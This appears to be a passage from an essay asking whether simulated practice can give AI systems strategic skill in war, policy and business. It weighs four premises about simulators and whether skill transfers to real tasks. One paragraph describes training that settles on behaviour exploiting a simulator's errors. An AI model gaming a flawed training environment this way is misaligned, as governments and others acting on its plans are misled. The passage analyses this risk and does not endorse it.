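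Silver and Sutton propose an "era of experience" in which agents would get that evidence from the world. Each agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of from short, separate conversations. A health agent, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise over many months and adjust its advice. This suits long tasks whose early results are informative. It doesn't solve the credit problem for a goal reached once in a decade, because a longer stream still contains very few such outcomes. Millions of agents that shared what they learned would have more outcomes to learn from, as long as their situations were similar enough.

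In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI systems can gather experience in the real world as quickly as they do in games. A program can play against itself as often as its developers like, but safety has limited how fast developers of driverless cars can gather experience on real roads. Much of the knowledge in organisations is also unwritten, so a system can learn it only by working there. Their argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous or hard to reverse, and weaker in online shopping, where a company can try thousands of prices in an afternoon.

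### Testing the whole argument

For manufactured feedback to produce competence at long tasks in war, policy and business, four things have to be true:

1. Somebody can build a simulator with adequate dynamics, a fair judge and the right tasks.
2. Its errors remain tolerable when a system optimises against it.
3. What the system learns carries over to the real task.
4. What carries over is skill, and not just a good fit to the designer's assumptions.

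Together, the four premises would extend Soares's claim that capabilities converge. Systems trained in different ways would develop similar strategic skills, even in fields where real-world feedback is rare. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be a 41% chance that all four were true. They aren't independent, though, because a simulator that resists exploitation is also more likely to teach something useful. If one premise is false, this route to competence fails, but a system might still become a good strategist by reasoning from what it had learned in other fields.

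Engineers have built good enough simulators for poker, walking robots and ordinary software but not, as far as anyone can check, for a national economy or a war. If economies and wars can't be simulated well enough, the capabilities of different AI systems should converge in programming and physics but remain uneven in strategy. These systems could then be superhuman engineers for years while giving conflicting advice on industrial policy.

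Engineers can test a suspicious trick learned in simulation on a real robot the same day, but there is no comparable test for a simulated war plan. If the simulator's errors are too serious to tolerate, training will still converge, but on behaviour that exploits them. Two laboratories using the same simulator might produce agents that recommend the same plan, and a government could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

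The evidence that simulated practice carries over to real tasks is mixed but gives some reason for optimism. Some robots trained without real-world data could walk in the real world, and Apple's agents improved on apps that their generator had not written. Results from the shops and OpenAI's assignments suggest that performance falls as tasks become longer and involve more people. If practice carries over poorly, systems will have to learn most of their strategic skill on the job. They could still converge on the same skills, but only as fast as they get feedback from events such as quarterly results, elections and wars, and the developers with the most widely used systems would learn first.

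A policy trained in simulation may succeed in the real world just because the world happens to match the simulator designer's assumptions, and nobody will notice until the match ends. To test for this, researchers could train agents in simulators written by people who disagree, such as economists from rival schools, and then give the agents a real problem that none of the simulators covered. If the agents made similar choices that worked, that would be good evidence of skill. If each agent instead followed the theory built into its own simulator, it would have learned that theory rather than the skill. Varying the assumptions within one simulator could also help, as varying friction does when training robots, provided that the true assumption is within the range.

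If this last premise fails, convergence could be misleading. Many developers now have language models write their environments, and those models learned from much the same text. Agents trained in these environments could agree about how regulators, customers and enemies behave because the environments were all built on the same guess.
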